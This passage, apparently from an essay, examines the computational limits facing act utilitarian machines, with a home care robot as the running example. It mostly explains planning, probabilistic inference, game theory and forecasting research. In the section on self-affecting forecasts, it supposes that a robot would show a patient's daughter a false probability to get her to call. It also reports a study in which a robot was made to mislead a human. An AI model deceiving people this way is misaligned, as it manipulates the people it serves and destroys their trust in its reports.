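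All this concerns finding any plan that reaches a goal, but an act utilitarian machine needs the best plan. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) reports that, when plans are judged by ranked moral values, comparing two given plans can be much easier than showing that no better plan exists.

### Why planners often succeed anyway

Planning programs nevertheless solve many large problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, such as stacking blocks, operating lifts and delivering goods. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the competition, solved 234 of them with a limit of half an hour per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, solved 245 but needed far more computing power.

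Some of these tasks had as many as 477 blocks, which require 228,006 conditions in Bylander's way of describing them, far more than thirty. But a planner doesn't have to search through all the states. It can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so 954 moves are always enough. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used this strategy.

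The strategy gives a plan that works but may not be the shortest. Finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, according to earlier results that Bylander cites. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say that finding the shortest is fundamentally harder. The high scores they report are therefore better evidence that a robot could complete a task than that it could find the best possible action. If moving blocks takes up a nurse's time, an act utilitarian has a reason to avoid every unnecessary move.

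Bäckström and Jonsson explain the gap between the theory and the test results by noting that most of the problems researchers use to test planners are NP-complete or tractable, although the language they are written in can express much harder ones. The worst-case result covers every problem that can be written in that language, including simulating a computer. It shows that no planner will be fast on all of them, assuming that PSPACE contains problems too hard for any polynomial-time method, but it doesn't show that a particular task, such as planning an evening's medication, is hard.

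Planning languages in which every problem is easy leave out a lot. Bylander found that planning becomes tractable if each action changes only one condition and never requires a condition to be false. Handing over a cup breaks this restriction, because the giver stops having the cup and the receiver starts having it. He concluded that restricting a general planner enough to guarantee speed would make it unable to express crucial knowledge. A designer can instead use a planner that is usually fast and accept that it will sometimes fail. Even the best system in the tests left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved.

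### Where the list of actions comes from

The planner in all these results receives its actions as part of the problem. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, for example, a file defines every available action. A robot in someone's home has no such file unless a person or another program writes one.

Suppose the patient refuses her tablet because tablets of that size stick in her throat. The robot could ring the pharmacist about a liquid version. Say this has an expected utility of 5 (another invented figure), compared with 3.1 for waiting an hour. If ringing the pharmacist isn't on the list, the robot will correctly calculate that waiting is the best of its four options, and it will wait. This is wrong under act utilitarianism, because the right action is the best of all those available to the robot, listed or not. Consulting the oracle would not reveal the mistake, because it only gives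 values for the actions the robot asks about.

It is also unclear what should count as one action. "Remind her" could mean using any of five wordings, at any of three volumes, in any minute of the next hour, which makes 900 actions. Stenseke notes that a machine moving through space may have infinitely many. Someone has to group them, and one group can include actions that differ in important ways, such as whether the robot speaks gently or sharply.

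A designer could try to include every action, but each extra one doubles the number of possible sets of actions. A more basic limit is that planning can be undecidable. Bylander recounts David Chapman's proof of this for a richer language, in which an action can introduce new objects. Later work traced the result to allowing infinitely many objects. With finitely many, a planner can always find an answer, though it may take a very long time.

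A language model might help by generating actions that the designer didn't foresee, such as ringing the pharmacist. Corrêa and colleagues see promise in combining the flexibility of these models with the guarantees of conventional planners. The guarantees would cover only the actions given to the planner. If ringing the pharmacist isn't among them, the planner can prove that waiting is the best option on its list, but the patient still won't be able to swallow her tablet.

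## Predicting what an action will cause

So far, an oracle has given the robot the value of each course of action. Without one, the robot must predict what a reminder, an hour's wait or a phone call would cause. It can seldom be certain, so it needs to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and revise them as it learns more about the evening.

### What a refusal reveals

A Bayesian network stores probabilities compactly. It consists of a diagram, whose arrows run from each fact to the facts that directly depend on it and never form a loop, and a small table of probabilities for each fact. The network below covers four yes-or-no facts about the patient's evening, with invented figures.

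| Fact | Depends directly on | Probability that it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The daughter visited | nothing | 0.2 |
| The patient has already had the tablet | the visit | 0.5 after a visit, otherwise 0 |
| The patient is confused | nothing | 0.1 |
| The patient refuses | the tablet and the confusion | 0.9 if she has had it; if not, 0.6 when confused and 0.2 when clear-headed |

To find the probability of one complete story, the robot multiplies one number from each row. Suppose the daughter visited and gave her mother the tablet, and the mother is clear-headed and refuses another. The probability of all this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081.

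To answer a question, the robot adds up the probabilities of the stories that fit. The stories in which the patient refuses total 0.306, and those in which she refuses and has already had the tablet total 0.09. Dividing the second total by the first gives a 29% chance, after a refusal, that she has had it, up from 10% before the robot spoke to her. The chance rises to 79% if the robot then learns that the daughter visited, but falls to 14% if it learns instead that the patient is confused, because confusion could explain the refusal on its own. Computer scientists call this kind of calculation inference.

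Four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations. A full table needs 15 probabilities, since the last follows from the others, while the network needs only eight. With thirty facts, a full table needs 1,073,741,823 probabilities, while a network in which each fact depends on at most three others needs no more than 30 × 2³, or 240.

The robot can use the network to choose actions only if the arrows point from causes to effects. Suppose the home's records show that nurses were usually alerted on bad evenings. A network with an arrow from "alert" to "bad evening" could fit those records as well as one with the arrow reversed, but a robot using the first network would avoid calling the nurse. Stenseke applies a network of eight facts to a runaway trolley, starting from whether it is a public holiday and whether it is raining. A machine can use this network to calculate how pulling a lever would affect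 the chance that the trolley hits five people, provided that the arrows are right.

### Small tables and long sums

The robot can easily store 240 probabilities for thirty true-or-false facts, but to answer one question it may have to add up the probabilities of about a billion combinations of those facts. A computer can do that. With a hundred facts there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, which would take 40 trillion years to add up at a billion a second. Better methods avoid most of this work on many networks, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in general.

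The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In an example from University of Illinois course notes, the puzzle is whether W, X, Y and Z can each be made true or false so that all three of these statements hold.

- X or Y or Z
- X or not-Y or not-Z
- X or W or Y

A fair coin toss sets the value of each letter. The network has a node for each coin, a node for each statement and further nodes that check whether all the statements hold. The final node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Here 11 of the 16 combinations work, so the probability is 11/16. A fast method for exact inference would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and these puzzles are as hard as anything in NP. Each statement depends on at most three letters, so the problem is hard even when the network's tables are small.

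The network also gives the number of solutions to the puzzle, which is 11/16 × 16 = 11. Counting solutions seems to be much harder than finding one. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting is intractable even for very restricted puzzles, and that for most of these even approximating the count is intractable. Stenseke credits the 1996 version with showing that exact inference is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are quick to check.

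### Why rough answers can be hard too

A robot hardly needs to distinguish a 29.4% chance from a 29% chance, so it could estimate the probability instead of calculating it exactly. It could simulate a thousand evenings with random numbers and count how often the tablet is taken. The estimate is usually within about three percentage points of the exact probability, whether the network has thirty facts or three thousand.

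The simple method needs many more simulations when the robot has observed something unusual, because it discards every simulated evening that doesn't match the observation. If the observed combination of facts comes up once in a million evenings, the robot has to simulate a billion to keep a thousand.

Cleverer methods waste fewer simulations, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard as well. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this holds whether the answer is allowed to be off by a fixed amount, such as five percentage points, or by a fixed factor. Using random numbers doesn't help in the worst case either, unless a conjecture that most theorists accept turns out to be false.

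Several kinds of network require much less computation. In a chain, each fact depends only on the one before, so the robot can work through the facts one at a time. Stenseke says the number of steps is proportional to nv², where n is the number of facts and v is the number of values each can take. For thirty yes-or-no facts, that is about 120 steps.

A more general condition is low treewidth, which means that a network's diagram is close to a simple branching tree. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, note that the usual exact method takes time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. Even a large network can therefore be quick to compute with if its facts aren't densely connected. They proved that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in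 polynomial time, unless a widely used assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles is false. A particular family of these networks might still be easy because of some other special feature.

Approximation also becomes feasible if no fact depends too sharply on others. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, note that their earlier hardness result relies on networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They found a fast randomised method for networks without such extreme probabilities. Huggins gives the exact condition, which limits the ratio between a fact's highest and lowest probabilities as the facts it depends on change. In the patient's network, the chance of refusal varies between 0.2 and 0.9, a ratio of 4.5. The tablet breaks the condition because its probability is 0.5 after a visit and 0 without one.

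Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy". This is a problem for a home robot, because many causal links in a home are almost certain. A pill on a tray goes where the tray goes, and a phone in a full sink gets wet. A designer could replace every probability of 0 with 0.01, but the network would then describe the home slightly wrongly, for example by giving pills a small chance of vanishing from trays. Stenseke makes the same point about simplifying a network's diagram, which can make the network easier to compute with but doesn't guarantee that it is still accurate.

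### Choosing again after seeing what happens

The robot can also act more than once. In the first table of expected utilities, reminding the patient was worth 2.0 and waiting an hour was worth 3.1. Those figures assumed that the robot would do nothing further after a failed reminder, for a total utility of −4. Suppose the robot can instead phone the daughter after a failed reminder, with an expected utility of 0.8. Reminding is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4. If waiting an hour leaves no time for a second attempt, waiting is still worth 3.1, and reminding is now the better choice.

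Computer scientists describe such problems as Markov decision processes. Each one has:

- a set of states, such as "tablet due, patient calm"
- a set of actions
- the probability of moving from one state to another after each action
- a reward for each move, which for a utilitarian machine would be the change in total wellbeing
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

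"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If it matters that the robot has already reminded the patient twice, the state has to include that fact. A solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state.

The robot can find the best policy for a limited number of steps by working backwards. It first finds the best action in each state when one step remains, then uses the values of those actions to find the best action when two remain, and so on. With 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, this takes roughly 400 million small calculations, or about a second on an ordinary computer. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) reports that polynomial-time methods exist for both limited and unlimited numbers of steps, though dividing the work among many processors probably can't speed it up greatly.

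*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* makes clear that this favorable result assumes the input lists every state. Thirty yes-or-no facts again give over a billion states. If the machine receives a short description of the facts and actions instead of the full list, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that no method is guaranteed to find the best policy in polynomial time. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

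The machine also has to know which state it is in, but the care robot can't see whether the patient has already swallowed a tablet. A partially observable Markov decision process allows for this by adding a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. The robot then keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it after each observation. This lets it work out when a question is worth asking. For example, asking the patient whether their daughter gave them their tablet could prevent a double dose, even though the question has no effect on the patient's body.

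Hidden facts make planning much harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the partially observable planning problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. A policy must cover every sequence of observations the robot might make. With three possible observations at each step, there are 59,049 sequences after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty.

### The version no algorithm can solve

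*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) showed that the partially observable problem is undecidable if the number of steps has no limit. The machine is given a description of the process and a threshold, and must determine whether any policy exceeds that threshold. The threshold may apply to the probability of reaching a goal or to the total reward, with or without a discount. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* adds that the result holds even if the machine observes nothing.

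This result holds only when some facts are hidden and time is unlimited. A machine can solve the problem if it always knows its state or if it has to finish within a fixed number of steps.

With a discount, the problem is undecidable only because the best policy's value may exactly equal the threshold. The machine can calculate that value to any desired accuracy. If the threshold is 5 and the best policy is worth 5.001, calculating the value to within 0.0005 is enough to show that it exceeds the threshold. But if the best policy is worth exactly 5, greater accuracy never settles the matter, and no algorithm can recognise every such tie. Treating 5 and 5.000001 as equal makes no practical difference to a care robot, so the discounted result shouldn't worry its designer much.

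### Looking a few steps ahead

A machine with a simulator can plan without listing every state. From its present situation, it tries each of four actions ten times in simulation, which gives 40 possible next situations. Repeating this from each new situation, for five steps in total, gives 40⁵, or 102,400,000, branches. The machine then works back towards the present, averaging the ten samples for each action and keeping the action with the best average.

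The amount of work is the same whether the home has a thousand possible states or too many to count, but each further step multiplies it by 40. At a million branches a second, five steps take under two minutes, six take over an hour and seven take nearly two days.

Ten samples can also miss a rare but serious outcome. If an action has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing the patient, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten samples includes the death. An act utilitarian robot should give that risk great weight, but it would usually leave it out of its calculation. A designer can use more samples, or make the simulator produce rare disasters more often and correct for this in the average, but someone has to think of the disaster first.

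The simulator's probabilities also need a source, and machines often learn them by trial and error. Stenseke notes that this has worked very well in games such as Go, where the situation is easy to represent and a bad move harms nobody. A care robot can't learn the effects of skipping heart tablets this way, because the trial could harm the patient.

### What discounting does

A plan may have effects long after the fifth step. Discounting makes it safe to ignore them, because it multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the reward at each step is between −10 and 10 points. The total reward after the first n steps, good or bad, is then at most 10 × γⁿ/(1 − γ) points. The table shows how many steps ahead the robot has to look for this limit to fall below one point, and how much computation that would take with the 40 branches per step used above.

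| Discount factor | Steps to look ahead | Branches | Weight on wellbeing 30 steps away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | about 100 million | about a billionth |
| 0.9 | 44 | about 3 × 10⁷⁰ | 4% |
| 0.99 | 688 | about 10¹¹⁰² | 74% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 100% |

The robot can stop at some step and calculate the largest error this could cause if the factor is below 1, but not if it is 1, because a large enough effect could then always lie beyond the last step it checked. A computer could finish only the first row's calculation by this method, and if each step is a day, that row's factor gives almost no weight to next month's suffering.

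Many utilitarians reject the discount on principle. Bentham counted the nearness of a pleasure as part of its value, but later utilitarians, including Henry Sidgwick, held that wellbeing is not worth less just because it comes later. They can still give a future benefit less weight if it is less likely to happen. For example, if there is a 1% chance each day that the patient will move into hospital and the robot's plan will fail, multiplying the benefit by 0.99 for each day of delay gives its expected value. But a designer who chooses 0.9 so that the program finishes in time is deciding how much the patient's future matters based on computing time.

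### When errors double

Even a perfect simulator can make wrong predictions if it starts from slightly inaccurate measurements. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Starting from 0.1, the twelfth result is 0.6. Starting from 0.1001, it is 0.0096. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos. The rule involves no chance, but each step doubles the difference between the two sequences until their values are no longer similar.

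The weather is the most familiar example. Stenseke recalls the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's remark that a butterfly flapping its wings could lead to a tornado a few weeks later. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately then extends the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate.

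The robot is missing a fact here, as it is when someone swallows a tablet out of sight of the camera, but better sensors help far less in this case. A faster computer doesn't help at all once the initial error has grown to cover the whole range of possible outcomes.

Much of a care robot's work isn't chaotic. If someone opens a window, the thermostat brings the room back to its usual temperature, so a small error shrinks instead of growing. Even when a system is chaotic, the robot can still use probabilities. It can't know in October whether the path will be icy on 20 January, but it may learn from records of past winters that there is ice on three mornings in ten, which is enough to calculate the expected utility of ordering grit. Chaos is a bigger problem for a version of act utilitarianism that judges an action by what actually happens, particularly if its effects over centuries count.

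### A robot that simulates the next ten seconds

A machine can also limit the growth of errors by predicting only a short way ahead and then measuring again. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a small wheeled robot that did this, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Its prediction system, called a consequence engine, simulated each action the robot could take next, together with the movements of anyone nearby, and gave each result a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

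Their introductory example has a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. The person is walking towards it.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action is equally safe for the person, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the one that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, deliberately bumping into the person. A utilitarian might instead add the two columns, which gives totals of 10, 20, 8 and 10 and leads to the same choice. The two methods would disagree if the collision reduced the danger to the person only to 7. The total would then be 11, so standing still would be better by the sum, but the robot would still go to the rescue under its own rule.

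In the experiments, other robots stood in for people and the hole was virtual. The robot updated its predictions every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each half second. Winfield and colleagues used this to test about 30 actions, looking ten seconds ahead for each. With the same computer, looking a minute ahead would have left time for only five actions. They also simulated each action only once, assuming that the other robots would keep moving in a straight line. This assumption was often slightly wrong, but the next prediction started from the robots' updated positions and corrected the error.

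The robot avoided the hole every time when it was alone. When one other robot was heading for the hole, it intercepted that robot in every run. In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time, and it rescued neither in about 14 runs. In one of these, it tried to help both, turned back and forth between them, and reached neither. It succeeded in other runs because small accidental differences in timing made it detect one robot's danger first.

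An act utilitarian would find this case easy, because saving either robot is better than saving neither and it doesn't matter which. A simple rule such as "toss a coin and stick to the result" would probably have improved the score. Winfield and colleagues deliberately didn't add one, because they thought such a rule should be chosen on ethical grounds and not by engineers. The failures happened because the robot kept switching between the two, so they aren't evidence that it predicted badly.

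Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the system in a simulated world of 25 squares, small enough for a program to check every possible course of events. They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They couldn't prove that neither "human" ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. They did prove that whenever the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that human didn't fall in. The robot's first move was partly why it couldn't always reach the humans. It couldn't detect that they were in danger until they had moved at least once, and by then it had always gone to the far corner, the safe square closest to its destination. Dennis and colleagues say that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked randomly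 among several safe squares.

In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used two walking humanoid robots, one of which played the human. The ethical robot guessed which of two places the human was heading for from the direction of its gaze, and assumed the human would walk there in a straight line. In four experiments, the robot stayed out of danger when nothing else was at stake, obeyed an order to go somewhere dangerous, blocked the human from reaching a dangerous place, and disobeyed an order when obeying would have kept it from blocking the human.

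The same prediction system can serve very different values. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a robot had information about which of two buttons would earn a reward and could point out that button to a human who lacked the information. It chose actions by scoring their predicted results for the human. When the researchers changed one line of code so that it scored the results for itself, it went to the winning button and ignored the human. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, it pointed the human to the losing button. In Gips's weighted sum, these changes move the weight on the human from 1 to 0 and then to −1.

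These robots worked in small arenas with an overhead tracking system, and the "people" were machines with simple programs, far easier to predict than a patient. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a more realistic case, in which a robot reminds someone to take her medicine and has to decide what to do if she refuses. They think their system could handle this because a health worker or a database could supply the predicted benefit and harm. This design is sensible, but the robot would not be making the hardest prediction itself.

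### Scoring a forecast and scoring a choice

The designer needs to know how accurate the probabilities are, whoever supplies them. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the robot gives a 0.7 chance that the patient will take her tablet after an hour, it scores 0.09 if she does and 0.49 if she doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Researchers can give an AI system and human forecasters the same questions about future events and compare their average scores.

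A better score doesn't always lead to a better choice. With the figures in the first table, waiting an hour is better than reminding the patient now if the chance of success after an hour is above about 0.62. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22 on average, close to the 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, but it leads the robot to remind the patient now, which is the wrong choice. A forecast of 0.99 scores 0.29, which is worse than always forecasting 0.5, but the robot still correctly waits.

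Forecasting questions are usually chosen so that their answers arrive within weeks or months and can be scored. A good average score on them is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict effects that take years to appear. It is also weak evidence that the system can predict rare disasters, because a forecaster who gives them a chance of zero will score almost perfectly until one happens. And because someone else writes the questions, they don't test whether a system would think to ask if a grandchild might find the tablet.

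Most forecasting questions are also about what *will* happen, while an agent choosing between actions needs to know what *would* happen after each of them. Only the forecast for the action it takes can be checked directly. If the robot waits and the patient takes her tablet at nine, nobody can check its forecast of how she would have responded to a reminder at eight. A hospital could instead choose at random between reminding and waiting for many similar patients and compare the results. That would show which works better on average, but not which would have worked for her that evening.

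## Predicting how people will respond

In the first table of expected utilities, phoning the daughter had a 0.8 chance of getting the patient to take her tablet. That figure combines several decisions by other people. The daughter has to answer and agree to speak to her mother, and her mother has to agree to take the tablet. If the chances of these three steps are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.94 (invented, like all the figures for this household), the chance of all three is about 0.8. If the daughter is in a meeting and has only an even chance of answering, the combined chance drops to about 0.42, and the expected utility of phoning drops from 1.8 to about −2.3.

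Most of the good or harm an action does depends on other people's decisions in this way. A warning helps only if somebody heeds it, and a broken promise does most of its damage through what people do once they stop trusting the person who made it. Unlike the fall of a dropped cup, the daughter's response depends on who is calling and why she thinks they are calling.

### What the daughter thinks the call means

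To predict her response, the robot has to infer things it can't observe. It needs to know what she believes, because if she gave her mother the tablet at four o'clock, she will say so and that will settle the matter. It needs to know whether she wants to keep her mother safe, let her mother run her own life, or something else. Her mood matters too, since after a bad day she may snap at her mother and make her more stubborn. Her response also depends on what she believes about the robot. If it has rung five times this week about minor things, she may ignore it. If she thinks it rings only in emergencies, she may run out of her meeting and drive home too fast.

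Stenseke lists goal inference among the abilities that researchers have modelled with Bayesian methods. Suppose the patient folds her tablet into a napkin. The robot estimates a 70% chance that she is saving it for after supper and a 30% chance that she means to throw it away. It then notices that she glanced at the camera first. If people who are hiding something do this 80% of the time and others do it 20% of the time, the chance that she means to throw the tablet away rises to 63%.

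This assumes she thinks the camera is on. If she thinks it's off, she is equally likely to glance at it whatever she intends, and the chance stays at 30%. So the robot can't work out what she wants from what she does without knowing what she believes.

People also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Recording whether each of ten people knows about the missed tablet takes ten yes-or-no answers. Recording whether each of them thinks each of the others knows takes 90. The next level, such as whether the son thinks the nurse thinks the daughter knows, takes 810. A good carer probably doesn't need that third level, and a robot might not either, but some plans fail because of what one person thinks another knows. For example, the son may stay at home because he thinks his sister knows.

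### Ten people with three responses each

Suppose the robot tells all ten people involved in the patient's care that she has stopped taking her tablets. Each can visit, phone or leave it to somebody else, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of responses. A computer can list these almost instantly. But if everyone then reacts twice to what the others did, each time in one of three ways, there are about 206 trillion possible sequences of responses.

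As with combinations of its own actions, the robot can avoid most of this work if the effects can be added together and people decide independently. Families don't usually meet these conditions, because ten visits on one evening aren't ten times as good as one, and people often decide whether to visit by guessing who else will.

### When everyone is guessing about everyone else

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose the patient also has a son, and the robot phones both children to say that somebody should visit. Whoever visits loses 4 points of wellbeing, so each child would like the other to go. If nobody goes, each loses 10 points from worry and guilt.

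A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. This game has two obvious ones, in which one child goes and the other stays at home. It also has a third, in which each goes with probability 0.6. A child who stays at home then loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average, the same as a child who goes, so neither has a reason to change. In this equilibrium there is a 16% chance that nobody goes.

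Phoning a second daughter to be safer could make it less likely that anyone goes. In the corresponding equilibrium for three people, each stays at home about 63% of the time, and the chance that nobody goes rises to 25%. These numbers describe ideal players, and a real family might do much better, but the robot still can't assume that each extra call improves the chance of success.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path with a start must also have an end, although the path may be far too long to follow. "Complete" means that the problem is among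 the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every problem in the class.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. Accepting an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a little by changing strategy, doesn't always make the problem easier. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that the problem is still PPAD-complete if the permitted gain has to shrink in inverse proportion to some fixed power of the game's size.

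A utilitarian machine would also need to find which equilibrium is best for everyone. In the family's game, the two children's combined loss is 4 points when one child goes, but averages 8 in the equilibrium with random choices. Finding an equilibrium that maximises the payoff to all the players is NP-hard, according to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008).

It isn't clear that a robot should look for equilibria at all. If no fast method exists for finding an equilibrium, people can't be relied on to find one either, so the equilibrium a robot predicts in a complicated game may never happen. The daughter may always go because she lives nearest, and a robot that knows this can make a good prediction without solving the game.

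The robot could also change the game by telling the son, "Please go. I'm asking your sister to stay at home." If each child does best by following the robot's advice as long as the other does, the advice forms a correlated equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time when everyone chooses once. In games that unfold over time, a related equilibrium in which choices may depend only on the current situation is PPAD-hard to find, even with only two players who take turns.

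### Two robots that see different things

People and machines can have trouble coordinating even when they share a goal. Suppose two robots have the same goal but cannot communicate. One watches a patient in her bedroom, and the other watches the pill dispenser in the kitchen. At each step, each robot picks one of four actions and then makes one of two possible observations.

For three steps, each robot needs instructions for seven cases: one before its first observation, two after the first and four after the second. This gives 4⁷, or 16,384, possible plans for each robot and about 268 million pairs of plans. For ten steps, each robot needs instructions for 1,023 cases, and the number of possible plans for just one robot has 616 digits.

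*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time method can solve, so the difficulty of this planning problem doesn't depend on a conjecture.

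A single robot with both sets of sensors would face the PSPACE-complete problem described earlier, which is probably easier. It could summarise everything it had seen as one set of probabilities. Two robots have no shared summary, and each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that if a channel makes every observation public, the problem becomes a single-agent one again.

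In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) report a less encouraging result, that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in each class of problems they studied. The two claims are probably compatible, because robots that don't share everything still have to work out what is worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein also found that a computer can solve some useful special cases in polynomial time when the agents are trying to reach a goal.

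A designer can coordinate two robots in one house by connecting them over a network. Coordinating a robot with a nurse is harder, because she can't report everything she has noticed and wouldn't follow every detail of a plan written for her.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can change what it predicts. Suppose the robot shows the daughter the chance that her mother will take tonight's tablet. The higher the figure, the less likely the daughter is to ring and encourage her. Suppose also that the real chance is 0.9 minus half the figure shown. If the robot shows 0.9, the real chance is 0.45. If it corrects the figure to 0.45, the daughter worries and rings, and the chance rises to 0.675. Only a figure of 0.6 is still accurate after she sees it.

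Mathematicians call this a fixed point. At least one exists whenever the real chance varies continuously with the forecast. With many people and many forecasts, finding one can be very hard. Chen and colleagues conclude that computing equilibria and computing fixed points are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the daughter rings only if the robot shows a figure below 0.5, and her mother takes the tablet with probability 0.8 if she rings and 0.3 if she doesn't. Any figure below 0.5 makes the real chance 0.8, and any other figure makes it 0.3, so whatever the robot shows is wrong. An act utilitarian robot would have a reason to show 0.4, which is false but gets the daughter to ring. That would work until she realised how the robot chose its figures.

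Even if the robot keeps its forecasts to itself, they can affect people through its behaviour. If it predicts that the patient will refuse an afternoon walk and therefore stops offering one, she won't go for walks. Its records will then show a long run of correct predictions, and nobody will find out that she would have said yes on one of those days.

### Six facts about 4,242 families

An act can affect someone's life for years, so act utilitarians also need to know how well anyone can predict the course of a life. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this in 2017 with data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

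The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. Participants had to predict six facts about each family when the child was 15. They received the answers for half the families, and the organisers kept the rest for testing. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many of them used machine learning.

The organisers scored the entries with R², which is 0 for a method no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship. They were about 0.05 for the child's grit, eviction, a caregiver losing a job and a caregiver taking part in job training. An R² of 0.2 means the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 11% smaller than from predicting the average every time. At 0.05 it is only 2.5% smaller.

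The best entries only slightly outperformed a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert. Even the two most different entries made predictions that were closer to each other than the best entry's were to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the teams had got about as much out of the data as the methods of 2017 allowed. It doesn't show how much they could have predicted with different data.

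### Why the predictions missed

Some of the same researchers later interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023). They concentrated on children whose grades the best algorithm had badly mispredicted.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the error in predicting children's grades into two parts. Some of it is irreducible error, which arises because children whose recorded data are identical can still get different grades, and no algorithm working from those data can tell them apart. The rest, learning error, is the gap between the grade the algorithm predicts for such children and their true average.

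The case of a boy the researchers call Charles shows how irreducible error arises. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked upstairs in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term those grades covered, he had moved to the basement and was often playing video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out. None of this had happened when he was nine, so nobody could have recorded it then.

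Other relevant facts existed but were missing from the data. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour looked after her before school and her grandparents gave her a stable address. Another girl, Hennessey, described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, which covered everything from coolness to physical fights.

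Collecting more facts about each family would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. If an expert reduced the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, an algorithm would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on about 2,000 families.

The interviews can't establish how common each cause is, because Lundberg and colleagues deliberately chose many of the worst predictions. It's also easy to find an explanation for a child's grades once they are known, so the researchers had someone who didn't know the grades lead each interview. They suggest that predictions over very short periods, such as a day, may be easier. Their findings therefore apply more to predicting the effects of moving the patient into a care home than to predicting the effects of tonight's tablet.

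### Hundreds of outcomes, millions of people

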